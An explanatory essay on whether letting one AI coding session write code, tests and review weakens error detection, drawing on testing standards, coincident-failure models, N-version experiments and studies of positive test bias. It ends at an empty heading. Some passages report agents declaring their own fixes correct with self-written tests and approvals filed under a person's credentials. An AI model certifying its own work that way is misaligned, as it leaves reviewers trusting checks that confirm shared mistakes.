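# Does merging independent testing into AI-assisted development weaken error detection?

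## What independent testing is and what AI-assisted development merges

Independent testing means having someone other than its author check a piece of software. Many projects have worked this way for decades, especially those in which a fault can kill someone or lose a spacecraft. The usual reason is that people overlook their own mistakes. One developer can now ask an AI model for a feature and get back the code, its tests and a review of both. Whether this catches fewer mistakes than the older division of labour depends on what the separation contributed to finding them.

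### A discount rule with a wrong boundary

Suppose a web shop's specification, the statement of what its software should do, says "Orders of €100 or more get 10% off." The programmer misreads this as "more than €100" and writes a condition that applies the discount when the total is greater than 100. She then writes three tests, all of which pass. They check that an order of €50 costs €50, an order of €150 costs €135, and an order of €100 costs €100.

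The third test is wrong in the same way as the code. A customer whose basket comes to exactly €100 should pay €90 but will pay €100.

Testers distinguish between errors, defects and failures. According to ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the entry-level syllabus of an international body that certifies software testers, a person's error produces a defect, which may cause a failure. Here the error is the hasty reading, the defect is the "greater than" sign in the code, and the failure is the overcharge. This defect could remain in the program for years without causing a failure if nobody spent exactly €100. Specifications and tests can also contain defects.

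A test oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right. In an automated test this is usually the expected value, such as the €100 in the third test. Glenford Myers's textbook *The Art of Software Testing*, which the University of Auckland's *Myers' testing principles* (2015) quotes at length, requires the tester to set the expected value in advance, because people who look at an output first tend to accept a plausible wrong answer. The shop's programmer did set it in advance, but this did not help, because the same person chose the value and wrote the code. Myers thought a programmer who had misunderstood the specification was likely to "carry the same misunderstanding" into her tests.

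She could also have missed the defect by never testing €100. That would have been less harmful, because the third test will fail when a colleague later corrects the code, and the colleague may well conclude that the correction was the mistake. Either way, this is a shared miss, a defect that both author and checker fail to notice, and here one person has both roles.

A second person working from the written specification would probably expect €90, so her test would fail. This is verification, which checks the software against its specification. Validation checks whether the software meets its users' needs. If the shop's owner wanted €100 orders to qualify but the specification mistakenly said "over €100", the code, the author's tests and the second person's tests would all agree with the specification, and the customer would still pay too much. Someone would have to ask the owner what was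 intended to find the mistake.

### Degrees and kinds of independence

ISTQB sorts testing independence into four degrees. Authors who test their own work have none, colleagues from the same team have some, testers from elsewhere in the organisation have a high degree, and testers from outside it have a very high degree.

Distance on the organisation chart is only part of it. IEEE (2005), the engineering association behind the verification and validation standard known as IEEE 1012, distinguishes three kinds of independence:

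- Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem.
- Managerial independence means that a separate organisation directs the checkers. They choose what to examine, how and when, and they report to the programme's managers without needing the developers' approval.
- Financial independence means that the developers do not control the checkers' budget, so nobody can cut short an awkward inquiry by moving the money.

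This wording comes from the 2004 edition. IEEE (2025) has since published a newer one, but *SWE-141*, part of NASA's software handbook, still describes the same three kinds in much the same terms.

Engineers call it independent verification and validation when a separate team checks a project in this way from start to finish. A project can have one kind of independence without the others. In the form IEEE calls classical, an outside organisation does the checking and has all three kinds. In the internal form, other staff from the developing company do the checking, and all three kinds weaken. The developers control the budget, the checkers face peer pressure, and they may miss an error because they share the assumptions that hid it from its author. In the modified form, which falls between these two, one lead contractor manages both development and checking. IEEE still considers the checkers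 financially independent because they have a separate budget. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter from a 1993 assessment of Space Shuttle software, is stricter, on the ground that the same organisation directs and funds both the checkers and the developers.

For technical independence, IEEE also wants the checkers to have their own tools. If they must share a tool with the developers, such as a compiler, IEEE wants them to test it first, because an error in the tool could hide an error in the software. This rule was written with compilers and simulators in mind, but an AI model that produces both the code and the tests is a shared tool in the same sense, and a much less predictable one than a compiler.

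ISTQB says that independence is not "a replacement for familiarity", since developers can efficiently find many defects in their own code. The National Academies chapter likewise recommends that the checking team include people who already know the system or can learn it quickly. The common advice is therefore to combine degrees of independence, with developers testing their own components, a test team testing the whole system, and people from the business deciding whether to accept it.

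ISTQB cites a single source for its claim that independence makes testers more effective, and the relevant part of IEEE 1012 is a set of definitions. Both documents record what experienced practitioners believe. That belief may well be right, but neither document includes data on how many defects independent testers find.

### One prompt, one session, one approval

Now suppose the shop's programmer uses a coding agent, an AI model that writes, runs and changes code over many steps with little human input. She types, "Add a 10% discount for orders over €100, with tests." Her prompt already contains the misreading. The agent finds the checkout code and adds the condition. It writes the tests in the same session, with the new code still part of the text the model works from, and one test expects an order of exactly €100 to cost €100. The agent runs the tests, they pass, and it opens a pull request,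 a proposed change that waits for someone's approval. The programmer skims the code, sees that every test has passed, and approves the code and tests together.

She did little that the guidance for these tools discourages. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to its agent Claude Code, advises users to give the agent a check it can run, such as a test suite. The agent then works and reruns the check until it passes. This design is sensible when the tests come from elsewhere. When the same session wrote both the code and the tests, the loop stops as soon as the two match, as they did from the start in the discount example. Teaching slides from UT Austin describe a similar case, in which data leaks between customers of a shared system. The agent changes the code, adds a test, runs the suite and declares its own fix correct.

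The toolmakers know about the problem. Anthropic recommends reviewing code in a fresh session, a new exchange that contains nothing from the one that produced the code, and suggests having one session write the tests and another the code. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that if a repository requires approvals, the developer who asked Copilot, GitHub's agent, for a change cannot give the required approval, and another reviewer must.

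That rule has an effect only where a project requires approvals, and the other reviewer need not always be a person. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can authorise Copilot to give approvals, although the setting is off by default. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of coding agents at a fintech startup, reports that approvals there were submitted under a person's credentials. Where that happens, a human name on an approval is weak evidence that a person looked at the change.

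### Five things an author and a checker can share

Calling the programmer's AI-written tests "not independent" is accurate but imprecise, because an author and a checker can overlap in five ways: they can be the same person, interpret the specification the same way, both see the code, use the same AI model, and both have an interest in shipping. The table compares the one-session workflow with three older arrangements. Its entries are rough, and a particular team could differ on any of them.

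| Shared by author and checker | Author tests alone | Colleague on the same team | Separate organisation | One-session AI workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Reading of the specification | Yes | Often | Less often | Yes |
| Sight of the code | Yes | Usually | Depends on the method | Yes |
| The AI model | If she uses one | If both use the same one | If both use the same one | Yes |
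| Interest in shipping | Yes | Mostly | Little | Yes |

The one-session workflow merges all five. In four of them it resembles the lone programmer of the first example, who was never independent either. It also adds a model, which can appear in any column. Two organisations with separate managers and budgets may still rely on the same model.

Even the first row is ambiguous, because someone who prompts an agent and then reads its code could count as either a reviewer or an author. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with public GitHub data in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. For 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person to examine the change was the developer who had invoked the agent; the corresponding figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Whether agent code got more or less independent review than human code depended on how they classified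 that developer. In the discount example, the developer is surely closer to an author, because the misreading was hers and she will bring it to the review.

Seeing the code matters for a reason specific to language models, which generate text piece by piece, with each piece depending on what is already there. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) argue in *On the risk of coding before testing* that the model therefore builds its tests partly from the faulty code, so that a wrong boundary in the code reappears as a wrong expected value in the test. A human author's code can influence her tests in a similar way, but she can set the work aside and return to it the next week, whereas a model's session carries its earlier output forward unless someone starts a new one.

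However, starting a new one does not correct a misreading. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models wrote test suites from the specification alone, and the researchers ran these against a correct human implementation. The suites passed the correct code in only 30 to 56% of cases. Some may have required details that the request left open, but that is also a way of misreading it. The researchers also ran the suites on wrong implementations that the same model had produced for the same request. Suites from GLM-5.2 rejected 84% of these, while suites from Fable 5, which had the best record on the correct human code, rejected only 13%. Such a low figure is what one would expect if the tests repeated the misunderstanding behind the code, but it is based on just seven repositories and has a plausible range of 1 to 29%.

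The same result bears on the fourth shared thing, the model. Two sessions of one model share the same training, and according to the UT Austin slides, a blind spot common to a family of models will recur at the review. We can't tell from the Fable 5 figures how much of the trouble comes from the wording of the request, which might have confused any reader, and how much comes from the model. Separating the two would require giving the same request to a different model or to a person.

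Managerial and financial independence exist to counter the interest in shipping. That interest is present even if the model wants nothing, because the programmer wants the discount live by Friday, the agent stops when the tests pass, and nobody in the workflow has a reason to delay the discount.

### Finding more defects, and whether it pays

Two questions tend to run together in arguments about all this. Do independent testers find more defects? And is the gain worth its cost?

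In the first, "more" should mean more of the defects that would otherwise have been missed. A project gains little if a tester reports ten defects that the author would have found the next morning. Accordingly, the main benefit ISTQB names is that independent testers recognise different kinds of defects than developers do.

On the second, Myers thought that testing by an objective outside party was "more economical", which is a much stronger claim than that it finds more errors. The University of Auckland lecturer who quotes him doubts this, and asks how likely an outsider is to know what the customer wants. The US Air Force told the committee behind the National Academies chapter that independent checking had caught errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, but that findings took longer to arrive the further the checkers were from daily development. ISTQB also mentions quarrels between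 testers and developers, delayed releases, and developers who stop feeling responsible for quality because someone else will check.

So a person can consistently answer yes to the first question and no to the second. A separate test team would very likely find the shop's wrong boundary, but it would cost far more than refunding €10 to the occasional customer. If the same misread boundary were in the dose limit of an infusion pump, the team would be worth its cost. An experiment that counts defects therefore cannot show that a company ought to hire testers, and a company's success without testers does not show that they would have found nothing.

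AI most directly affects the cost of independent testing. A second session with a model is cheap compared with a tester's salary, so the old objection about expense is much weaker for that sort of check. The doubt is now whether a second session finds anything new when it starts from the same prompt and runs on the same model.

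## Why a second checker finds what the first one misses

A second checker is useful only if it catches defects that the first one missed. Two checkers who each miss one defect in five would together miss about one in 25 if they err independently, but still one in five if they overlook the same defects. Their individual miss rates are therefore not enough to work out how many defects will get past both.

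### A program with 100 defects

Suppose a program contains 100 defects and a programmer reads the code to find them. Eighty are easy to find and 20 are hard. She misses each easy defect 10% of the time and each hard one 60% of the time. On average she overlooks 8 easy defects and 12 hard ones, so 20 remain.

A second programmer with the same skills now reads the code without having spoken to the first. Of the 20 defects the first reader missed, 12 are hard, compared with one in five of the original 100. The second reader misses about 7 of those 12 and about 1 of the 8 easy ones, so 8 defects remain. If the second reader missed only 20% of the remaining defects, 4 would remain. The defects left for a third reader are harder still, and 4.4 remain after that reading, whereas a constant 20% miss rate would leave 0.8.

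The result improves if the second checker finds different defects hard. Suppose she is a tester who runs the program instead of reading it. She also misses 20 defects when she works alone, but she and the reader each find the other's 20 hard defects easy. The remaining 60 defects are easy for both. Together they miss 3, fewer than independence predicts, even though the tester is no better than the second reader was.

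Repeating the same check normally finds nothing new. If a test suite misses 20 defects, running the same suite again on the same code will usually miss those 20 too.

| Who checks | Calculation | Defects left |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 80 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.6 | 20 |
| Two checkers, if their misses were independent | 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 4 |
| Two readers of the same kind | 80 × 0.1² + 20 × 0.6² | 8 |
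| Three readers of the same kind | 80 × 0.1³ + 20 × 0.6³ | 4.4 |
| A reader and a tester with different hard defects | 60 × 0.1² + 40 × 0.1 × 0.6 | 3 |
| A checker that repeats its own first pass | As for one reader | 20 |

### The models behind the arithmetic

Engineers first developed the theory for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority decides the output. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why the versions are unlikely to fail independently, even when the teams have no contact. Independence had seemed a natural assumption because hardware designers had long assumed it when using duplicate components in the same way. Eckhardt and Lee's model starts from the share of programmers whose program would fail on a given input. Littlewood, Popov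 and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, later applied the same mathematics to looking for faults in a single program.

Let m(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen checker of a certain kind misses defect x. If two such checkers work separately, they both miss x with probability m(x)². Averaging over all the defects gives:

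chance that both miss a random defect = (mean of m)² + variance of m

The first term is the prediction from independence. The variance measures how much defects differ in difficulty. It cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every defect is equally hard to find. In the example, the mean is 0.2, so the first term is 0.04. The variance also happens to be 0.04, so two readers leave 8 defects instead of 4.

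The two checkers in this model exchange no information. Eckhardt and Lee give the example of two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. Someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails together 26% of the time rather than 25%, because they share the condition, just as two readers share the defect.

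Low miss rates do not imply independence either. If every reader finds the same 99 of 100 defects, a second reader finds nothing new, even though the first missed only one.

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in real programs, so they tried distributions they thought plausible. In one, a single version fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. A voting system would then need five versions to get below one failure in a billion if the versions failed independently, but under the model it needs 17.

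Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended this to versions that different methods produce. For two kinds of checker, A and B, the equation becomes:

chance that both miss a random defect = (mean of m for A) × (mean of m for B) + covariance of the two

The covariance is positive if defects that are hard for A to find tend to be hard for B too, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. For the reader and the tester it is −0.01, which lowers the 4 to 3. Littlewood and colleagues thought a negative covariance unlikely between programs but more plausible between methods of finding faults, since different methods can target different faults. They also proved that a mixture of methods can be better even without a negative covariance. If two rounds of A would leave as many defects as two rounds of B, one round of each leaves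 fewer, unless every defect is exactly as hard for A to find as it is for B.

Littlewood and colleagues applied the model to an earlier experiment with railway signalling software. Its designers had put eight faults, taken from those found at signalling contractors, into each of two simulated programs. They trained some computer science students to read code and others to test it. One fault got past 94% of the 36 testers but only 15% of the 27 code readers, while another got past 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers. From miss rates like these, Littlewood and colleagues calculated that two readings would leave 24.4% of the faults, two rounds of testing 30.6%, and one of each 18.9%. If reading and testing missed faults independently, the mixed pair would leave 20.6%, so the covariance was slightly negative overall. In one of the two programs it was slightly positive, but the mixed pair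 still left fewer faults than two readings or two rounds of testing. These results are calculated from individual miss rates on only 16 faults, and no reader and tester worked as a pair.

One group of faults in that experiment concerned a rule for labelling train routes. Engineers at the contractors made mistakes with these labels both when writing them and when checking each other's. In the laboratory, code readers missed 70% of such faults and testers missed 29%. A colleague who reads the code may therefore tend to miss the same kinds of mistakes its author tends to make, and running the program may be a better second check than having someone else read it.

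### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, measured how much programmers' failures overlap. They had 27 students at two American universities write the same program separately. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch a missile interceptor, which meant evaluating 15 conditions, many of them geometric. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification to remove ambiguities exposed by an earlier experiment. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of another program that had already been tested on several million cases.

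Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to a calculation in *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Contact between students probably doesn't explain the common faults, because they all turned up at both universities, one in Virginia and the other in California.

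Some of these faults were mathematical misunderstandings. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but can fail in borderline cases when the computer rounds. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everybody, which is also the idea behind Eckhardt and Lee's model. They did not think the specification was to blame. When they asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Knight and Leveson also suggested that compilers and tests remove the random slips but leave the common misconceptions.

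The experiment drew years of criticism from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson had studied a casual classroom exercise rather than N-version programming as UCLA practised it. They said the task was too small, the testing was inadequate, and the programmers followed no common standards. They pointed to their own experiment with six programs in six languages, where the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them.

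In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The students had tested their own work before the 200 acceptance tests, and the programs in both experiments were small by industrial standards. They also objected that testing independence requires measuring how often programs fail on the same input, which the UCLA group had not reported, rather than counting identical faults. In Knight and Leveson's own data, many of the faults that caused joint failures looked unrelated and were in quite different parts of the programs. They also cited a NASA-led team that included one of the critics, John Kelly. That team measured joint failures in 20 programs developed at four universities by a method close to UCLA's, and it also rejected independence.

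The NASA result is the strongest part of the reply because it answers the objection about method with data. The critics may still have been right that careful development reduces the overlap. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, credit a later experiment by Cai and colleagues with showing that better training, stable specifications and cleaner procedures can cut joint failures drastically. Knight and Leveson concluded that independence did not hold for their problem, and that engineers should be wary of calculating the reliability of a safety-critical system as if it did. They did not claim that N-version programming was useless. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, have since found the same lack of independence in AI-written programs, counting 429 joint failures among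 48 programs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

All of this concerns people (or models) who write programs, and checking is a different task. But Knight and Leveson argued that if programmers are likely to make a certain mistake, the people who write the tests are likely to make it too. They cited a study of eight programs by Shimeall and Leveson, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. The study gives their argument some support, but it doesn't measure how often an author and a tester overlook the same thing.

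### What the models leave open

To apply the equations to a particular author and tester, a project manager would need to know how likely each is to miss each defect. No ordinary project has those numbers, because a person can see a piece of code for the first time only once, and a defect that both people miss goes unnoticed until it causes a failure. If each misses 20 defects in 100, the number missed by both could be anything from none to 20, and the theory does not narrow that range.

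Popov and Strigini (1998), in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*, point out that both models describe what to expect on average from a randomly chosen pair of versions, and that a specific pair may behave quite differently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in their survey *Modelling software design diversity*, conclude that someone has to assess the actual dependence, and that this is hard. The railway experiment suggests that a company could partly get around this problem by measuring how often its code readers and its testers miss each type of fault, and using those rates to plan the checking of similar programs. How similar a program would have to be is a matter of judgement.

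We also cannot tell from the models which of the five things that an author and a checker can share, from the person to the interest in shipping, causes the overlap. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) similarly divides independence in AI-assisted work into model, context, criterion and responsibility. It treats the question of which of these reduces shared failures as open.

Defects also differ in the harm they do, so a method that finds many faults may find mostly those that rarely cause a failure. Littlewood and colleagues show that the same equations hold if each fault is weighted by the failures it causes, but a project seldom knows these weights before release either.

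### When several cheap checks are enough

When checkers tend to miss the same defects, each extra check finds fewer new ones, but seldom none. If the first reader misses 20 defects, adding the tester with different blind spots leaves 3. Adding two more readers like the first instead leaves 4.4, and adding three leaves 2.6. If the tester costs more than those three readers, the readers are better value, at least when measured by missed defects. This calculation leaves out false alarms, which somebody has to read and which can increase with every extra check.

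Independence does not make up for poor checking either. Suppose a checker has a 50% chance of missing any defect, easy or hard. Her misses have zero covariance with any other checker's, so she is strictly independent. She would still leave 10 of the 20 defects the first reader missed, whereas an ordinary second reader would leave 8. The benefit of switching to a different method therefore depends on both how good that method is and how little its misses overlap with those of the first.

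These figures assume that the team deals with a defect as soon as one checker reports it. If three readers instead voted on each suspected defect and the majority decided, they would leave about 15 of the 100 defects unfixed, because most readers miss each hard defect and outvote the one who noticed it. A very large panel would leave all 20 hard defects unfixed. Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect in programs, where adding versions makes the vote worse on inputs that more than half of all programmers get wrong. Voting helps where most versions are right, and in Ron and colleagues' experiment it cut average failures per million inputs from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three.

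Repeating a low-effort check works only if each repeat has a new chance of finding the defect. A second AI session probably falls somewhere between a second reader and a rerun of the same tests, since it can take a different path through the code but has the same training. Repetition also doesn't help with defects that the check can't find. If readers of the code can never find 5 of the 20 hard defects, at least 5 will remain however many readers there are, but a single tester for whom those five are easy to find will usually catch at least four of them.

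The web shop's misread discount is a defect of this sort. The programmer's prompt contains her misreading, so ten fresh sessions that review the code against only that prompt cannot detect that the boundary is wrong, even though they might well catch more slips and forgotten cases than one busy colleague with the specification would.

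## Controlled experiments with human programmers and testers

To measure what the theory leaves open, researchers could in principle give many programmers the same specification, have half of them test their own programs and outsiders test the rest, allow everyone the same number of hours, and count the remaining defects. The experiments closest to this design all changed something besides who did the testing, usually the number of people working.

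### Teams with and without independent testers

*Truth and myth of independent software testing* (Sunyaev and Basten, 2015) compared six teams of five students who had built functionally identical systems. Three teams tested their own systems, and separate testing teams tested the other three. The independently tested systems provided their intended functions more completely, as measured by function point analysis, which sizes software by what it does for its users. T-tests comparing the two groups' averages supported the difference.

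Three teams on each side is very few. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six teams get independent testing, so even if the testing arrangement made no difference, the independently tested systems would take the top three places one time in 20. A t-test can give a smaller p-value, but only by assuming that the scores are normally distributed, which can't be checked with three scores per group.

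Completeness is also only an indirect measure of error detection. A system may end up more complete because outsiders found its defects, or because handing over the testing gave its developers more time to finish it. The testing teams also added people to the work. Sunyaev and Basten show that the whole arrangement worked better in their course, but not how much of the benefit came from the testers being outsiders.

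A more ambitious study, funded by NASA's Langley Research Center, ran at Virginia Tech in the autumn of 1995. Two groups received the same requirements, and each designed, coded and tested its own software. One group also had an independent verification and validation team, which used a modified form of the US Army's Software Engineering Evaluation System (SEES). Arthur and Groener (1997) later assessed SEES phase by phase in *An Assessment of SEES Based on Operational Experiences*.

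The researchers recorded when each group detected its faults and how long it took to remove them. Arthur, Gupta and colleagues (1996), in *Reducing the Mean Time to Remove Faults Through Early Fault Detection*, reported that the group with the independent team detected errors earlier and needed substantially less time to remove them. *Verification and Validation Without Independence* (Arthur and Nance, 2000) gives the size of both effects, though only in relative terms: the group detected errors a full phase of development earlier and removed them with half the effort. *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998), a technical report on the study, states that the same group's finished system was also substantially more robust when tested for correct operation.

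Arthur and Nance offer a plausible explanation. The independent team questioned ambiguous statements in the requirements and design documents, and a misunderstanding cleared up at that stage never reaches the code. In the web shop, somebody would ask whether an order of exactly €100 qualifies before the programmer writes the condition. The group with the independent team also produced much better documentation, which the researchers attributed to constant oversight and to the checkers' insistence that the developers deal with every anomaly. This second benefit comes from having checkers who are hard to ignore and has little to do with their seeing what others overlook.

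Arthur, Gröner and colleagues (1999), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of independent verification and validation*, conclude that independent checking adds significant value, and the technical report supports this with a statistical analysis. This evidence is weaker than the statistics suggest, because the study had only one group with independent checking and one without. With only two groups, the analysis has to treat each fault as a separate observation, even though the same few people made and repaired all the faults in each group. If one group had better programmers, nearly every fault would reflect that, and a significance test could not separate their skill from the effect of the checking.

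*A Study and Project-Based Evaluation of the Software Engineering Evaluation System (SEES)* (1997), another report from the project, calls the study a "quasi-experiment", meaning that it lacked some of the controls of a true experiment, and describes it as a proof of concept for a more expensive one to follow. The later papers make stronger claims. The full title of Arthur and Nance's paper calls verification without independence "a recipe for failure", and the paper defends independent checking against complaints about its cost. The independent team was again extra labour, and Arthur and Nance quote an estimate that this adds 10 to 18% to development costs on ordinary projects. Their result also conflicts with NASA's own comparison of four flight software projects in *A practical experience with independent verification and validation*, where independent checking improved neither the process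 nor the product.

*Cleanroom Software Development* (Selby, Basili and Baker, 1987) compared more teams. In Cleanroom, developers never run their own code. They specify and design it formally and read it until they are satisfied that it is correct. Other people then test it on inputs chosen to resemble normal use. Oruganti, who analysed a later replication of a Cleanroom experiment at Miami University, says the idea is to get correctness from a coherent, readable design instead of relying on test runs.

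In the 1987 experiment, 15 teams of three each wrote the same system, in 800 to 2,300 lines of code. Ten teams used Cleanroom and five used a more traditional approach. The Cleanroom programs met the requirements more completely and passed a higher share of the tests that imitated normal use. All ten Cleanroom teams made every scheduled delivery, compared with two of the other five. However, four of the ten Cleanroom teams delivered less than 91% of the required functions. Of the Cleanroom developers, 86% said that to some extent they missed running their programs, but this was unrelated to the quality of their programs.

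Cleanroom changes several things at once, so the experiment is weak evidence that independent testing itself helps. Developers who can't run their code have a strong reason to read it carefully, and the formal design might have helped even if they had tested the code themselves. The experiment does suggest that developers lose less than one might expect by giving up the cycle of running and fixing code, which coding agents now depend on.

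### Positive test bias

Other experiments look at which tests people choose rather than at the finished product. They study positive test bias, the tendency to choose tests that show a program working over tests that could show it failing. In *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals*, Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues (1993) reviewed their own work and concluded that testers run about four positive tests for every one that challenges the program.

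A test is positive if it gives the program input it is meant to accept, and negative if it doesn't. In the web shop, orders of €50 and €150 are positive tests, while an order for minus three umbrellas is negative. In two experiments reported in *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994), people tended to test only the intended functions described in the specification. They largely didn't test what happens when a customer does something the specification doesn't mention.

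Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994), in *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, varied the testers' expertise, the completeness of the specification, and whether the program contained errors. They found strong positive test bias in every condition. More expert testers showed somewhat less of it, but the advanced testers were senior and graduate students of computer science, so the results are weak evidence about testers with decades of experience. Errors in the program sometimes made the bias worse, although one might expect testers to become more suspicious of a program after seeing it fail.

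A complete specification also reduced the bias somewhat, perhaps because the fullest specifications in these experiments stated what the program should do with invalid input as well as valid input. A tester who merely worked through such a document would try both, without needing to be any more sceptical. A second study by Leventhal and colleagues, in which testers talked aloud as they worked, fits this explanation because the testers took their hypotheses about the program from its specification.

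Leventhal and colleagues report that skilled computer scientists who had no specification invented one and tested against it, and that their tests were still mostly positive. A tester is in a similar position when a feature began as a one-line prompt. She has to supply the missing requirements from her own idea of what the feature is for, and she will then tend to confirm them.

The four-to-one ratio compares the number of tests of each kind and does not directly measure how many defects they find. An order of exactly €100, for example, is valid input, so testing it counts as positive, but with the right expected value it is the test that exposes the shop's defect. A tester who tried every boundary in the specification would look heavily biased by this measure but might still find many defects. There is some evidence that the bias does harm in practice. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering*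 (2017), a review of the research, cites two studies that link more defects in released software to confirmation bias in testing, the broader tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

The testers in these experiments worked on programs that the researchers had prepared, with or without errors. They had no code of their own to defend but still showed the bias, so separating the tester from a program's author doesn't remove it. The experiments did not compare authors with outsiders, and authors may well be worse. But an outsider who is given a specification and told to test the program will probably spend most of her time confirming that it does what the specification describes.

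Working as a tester does not seem to reduce confirmation bias much. Calikli and Bener (2014), in *Empirical analysis of factors affecting confirmation bias levels of software engineers*, gave people in the industry reasoning tasks adapted from psychology. Researchers showed less confirmation bias than people with other job titles, including testers, and years of experience in development or testing made no difference. The tasks measured general reasoning rather than how people test a particular program, so this is indirect evidence against the idea that a company can get sceptical testing just by giving the work to someone with the job title of tester.

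### When testers are short of time

Independent testers often work at the end of a project, when the deadline is near and the developers have used up the spare time. Salman (2019), in *The effects of confirmation bias and time pressure in software testing*, examined whether this time pressure strengthens confirmation bias. She had 42 students design tests from the specification of a music-playing application. Half had 30 minutes and frequent reminders of the time, and the other half had an hour.

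She defined the two kinds of test differently from Leventhal's group. A test was consistent if it checked anything the specification stated, including statements about bad input, and inconsistent if the tester had to think of the case herself. For example, if the specification says that a phone number field rejects letters but never mentions plus signs, typing letters is a consistent test and typing a plus sign is an inconsistent one. This seems the better definition for judging a second checker, because inconsistent tests cover cases the specification's author did not foresee.

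Although the students had been encouraged in every preparatory lecture to think up inconsistent tests, every one of them covered a larger share of the possible consistent tests than of the inconsistent ones. The scoring makes this result look somewhat stronger than it is. The researchers listed 18 consistent tests and 50 inconsistent ones, so a student who wrote five of each would have covered 28% of the first and 10% of the second, and would count as biased. But the students also wrote far more consistent tests than inconsistent ones.

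Time pressure made no significant difference to the bias. If anything, the hurried group showed less of it. The group with an hour wrote 21 more consistent tests than the group with half an hour, and almost the same number of inconsistent ones. In interviews with 12 practitioners, however, time pressure came up as a major cause of the bias.

Salman, Turhan and colleagues (2023), in *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, repeated the experiment three times and pooled the results with those of the original. In the pooled data, time pressure significantly increased confirmation bias, which agrees with the practitioners' view. Results differed from site to site, and the researchers could not find out why. The original experiment had only 21 students in each group, too few to refute the practitioners' view, so the pooled result deserves more weight.

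Schedule pressure can affect an outside tester as easily as the programmer who wrote the code. Managerial independence could protect the tester, but even a tester from another department has little of it if the project manager controls her hours.

Language models may also show confirmation bias. In *A Vision for Debiasing Confirmation Bias in Software Testing via LLM*, Salman, Waseem and colleagues (2025) looked for it in tests that ChatGPT designed and proposed a system of several AI agents to reduce it. As the title indicates, the system has not yet been tested.

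### What changes when the checker is somebody else

If independent testers share the programmer's preference for tests that confirm the code works, separating testing from programming has to help in some other way. It may help because people are less critical of their own reasoning than of other people's. The best evidence for this comes from psychology research that doesn't involve software.

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, had people solve reasoning problems and give an argument for each answer. The participants then judged arguments for the same problems that were presented as other people's, though one was their own. Among those who didn't notice this, 56% in one experiment and 58% in the other rejected their own argument, and they rejected it more often when their answer was wrong than when it was right.

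The design is unusually well controlled. The same person wrote and judged the argument, so knowledge and ability stayed constant, and only her belief about whose argument it was changed. A second checker may therefore be useful simply because she has no stake in the reasoning, even if she is no more skilled than the author and no less prone to positive tests. It is uncertain how far this carries over to code. The arguments were short and the problems had definite answers, whereas a programmer may have spent a week on her code and may know about difficulties that an outsider would overlook.

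A second reader who works from the specification can also catch a misreading, as in the discount example. She may notice omissions in the specification too, but the experiments on test choice suggest that most testers will not look for them.

Another question is whether the second checker should see the code. Leveson, Cha and colleagues (1990), in *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection*, studied self-checks, which are instructions added to a program to test whether its results make sense while it runs. In the web shop, a self-check might raise an alarm whenever a discount increases the price. Twenty-four programmers first wrote self-checks from the specification alone. Each then read the code of a program that someone else had written for Knight and Leveson's missile interceptor experiment, and added more checks.

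Checks based on the specification alone were less effective than the same checks combined with ones based on reading the code. Adding checks can't reduce the number of faults detected, but reading the code made a worthwhile difference. The checks also exposed faults that a comparison of 28 versions of the program on a million inputs had missed, apparently because a self-check can test intermediate results, while a comparison of versions covers only the final answers.

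This experiment complicates the idea that a checker should never see the code, because an outsider who reads the code can find weak points that the specification doesn't reveal. But the programmers wrote their first checks before they saw any code, so they had already formed their own view of what the program should do. The code's author can't work in that order, and neither can an AI session that writes the code before the tests.

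Self-checks were only a partial success in the experiment. The programmers wrote checks of very different quality. Some checks that might have worked were in the wrong place, and many reported errors that did not exist. The choice of second checker may matter as much as the checker's independence.

### More testers or more independence

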